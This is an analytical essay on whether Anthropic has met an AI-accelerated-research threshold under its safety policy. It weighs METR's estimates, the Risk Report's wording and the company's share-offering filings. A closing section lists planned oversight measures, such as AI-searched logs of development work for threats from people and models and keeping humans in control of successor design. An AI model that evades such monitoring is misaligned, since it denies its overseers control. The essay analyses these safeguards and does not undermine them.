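Even with METR's own baseline, a doubled pace would have put Anthropic only 1.6 points above METR's line after a year, which is less than the uncertainty in a single new model's score. A ratio of 2 is also well within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If 1.9 is the median and the errors above it follow a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%. This estimate accounts for errors in the scores but not in the assumptions about test difficulty.

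More months of scores will not quickly show whether the pace has doubled. Over two months, scores would rise by 4.8 points at METR's slope and by 5.1 at exactly double the earlier pace, a difference too small to detect.

So the outcome depends on what Anthropic does with an unclear result. Under its policy, Anthropic itself determines whether it has met the threshold, and the policy doesn't specify how confident it must be. Until September, Anthropic treated inconclusive evidence in its system cards as a reason to say that it had not crossed the threshold. That is a poor rule for a warning sign, because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produced them.

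Because of the word "expect", Anthropic doesn't have to prove that last year's pace was at least 30.6 points if it has good reason to think next year's will be. Starting from METR's line, the pace would have to rise only about 5% further. METR's main value of 1.9 describes the past, so it can't confirm or refute such a forecast.

### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the company's models as of 15 July. Its public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) notes that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's production systems.

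Anthropic was less definite in the private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. It still considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR's figure of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's leading indicators came from this version.

The public wording was technically true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. This seems right, especially since Anthropic thought the true value could be above 2.

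METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, the same day as its main assessment. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it called an early warning threshold. Zinner notes, though, that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

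The cause of the 2025 speed-up was also in doubt. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced it, though it believed its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. An indicator of 1.97, or even 2.1, would not have been enough to show that the threshold had been met without a judgment about the cause.

Anthropic changed its position in its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might recognize a significant acceleration only after the fact. A week later, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reports that the company based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future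 models. At that point it had not designated any current model as over the threshold.

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, went further on 6 November and concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. As a claim about the pace so far, this holds only if "about twice" counts as twice and no extended stretch before October 2025 was much faster than the average. METR's published numbers are consistent with that but don't establish it. The conclusion is much stronger as a claim about what Anthropic should expect.

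Anthropic reached the same conclusion within days, though on different grounds. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, stated that the company had determined that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic relied on its overall pace and its expectations for later models, not on observations of the models it already had. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic called that conclusion uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the whole company.

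The determination is hard to check because Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its forecasts for future models are also redacted from METR's assessment.

The statement deserves some weight because it appears in a filing, and a company can be sued for hiding a known risk from investors. That legal risk may also encourage a company to disclose a risk before it is sure. The claim that Anthropic's AI is speeding up its research is also attractive to people deciding whether to buy 825 million shares. These incentives make the filing weaker evidence than a published forecast would be, but they don't explain why Anthropic moved from "may imminently meet" to "have met" in eight days.

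In the same filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the underlying data and the implications. It had also promised in the Mythos 5.2 card to publish more on overall trends in acceleration. Anthropic came close to saying that it has also met the threshold on observed progress when it broadly endorsed METR's conclusions in its letter to the British committee on 4 December.

### What the policy requires now

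Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. In its policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Under those recommendations, a developer would have to make a strong argument that not even a state-backed group or the developer's own employees, including its chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models.

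The company's own plans are more modest, and some are already under way:

| Planned measure | Known status |
|---|---|
| Ambitious research projects on security against the best-equipped attackers | Launched by April 2026; the policy calls for completing them |
| Logs of all critical AI development work, which AI searches for threats from people and models | Not stated |
| Systematic alignment assessments, including study of models' inner workings | Not stated |
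| Internal testing that finds more ways around safeguards than outside bounty hunters do | Goal completed in October 2026 |

The completed goal is narrower than the measure in the policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that the company compared with bounty programs for its biological weapons filters, while the policy refers to deployment safeguards in general.

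The logs address a danger Anthropic raised in its filing, that it may lose sight of parts of its own development process as Claude takes over more of the work. Anthropic also says it has no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible, and that it is considering a policy change to keep humans in control.

One clause commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment if it has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In November, OpenAI's best model was only about five points behind Anthropic's on Epoch's public index, so Anthropic could hardly claim to have such evidence.

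The threshold also helps determine when Anthropic must obtain an external review. It must do so whenever a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold, and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. In its plans for the threshold, Anthropic separately promises Risk Reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert. It could therefore make only a weak argument that the external review requirement does not yet apply because its determination rests on future models and it does not count Mythos 5.2 as having met the threshold.

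Such a reviewer would see the report with almost nothing removed, have 30 days to comment publicly, and judge whether the redactions for everyone else were reasonable. The reviewer would still have to protect confidential information. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027.
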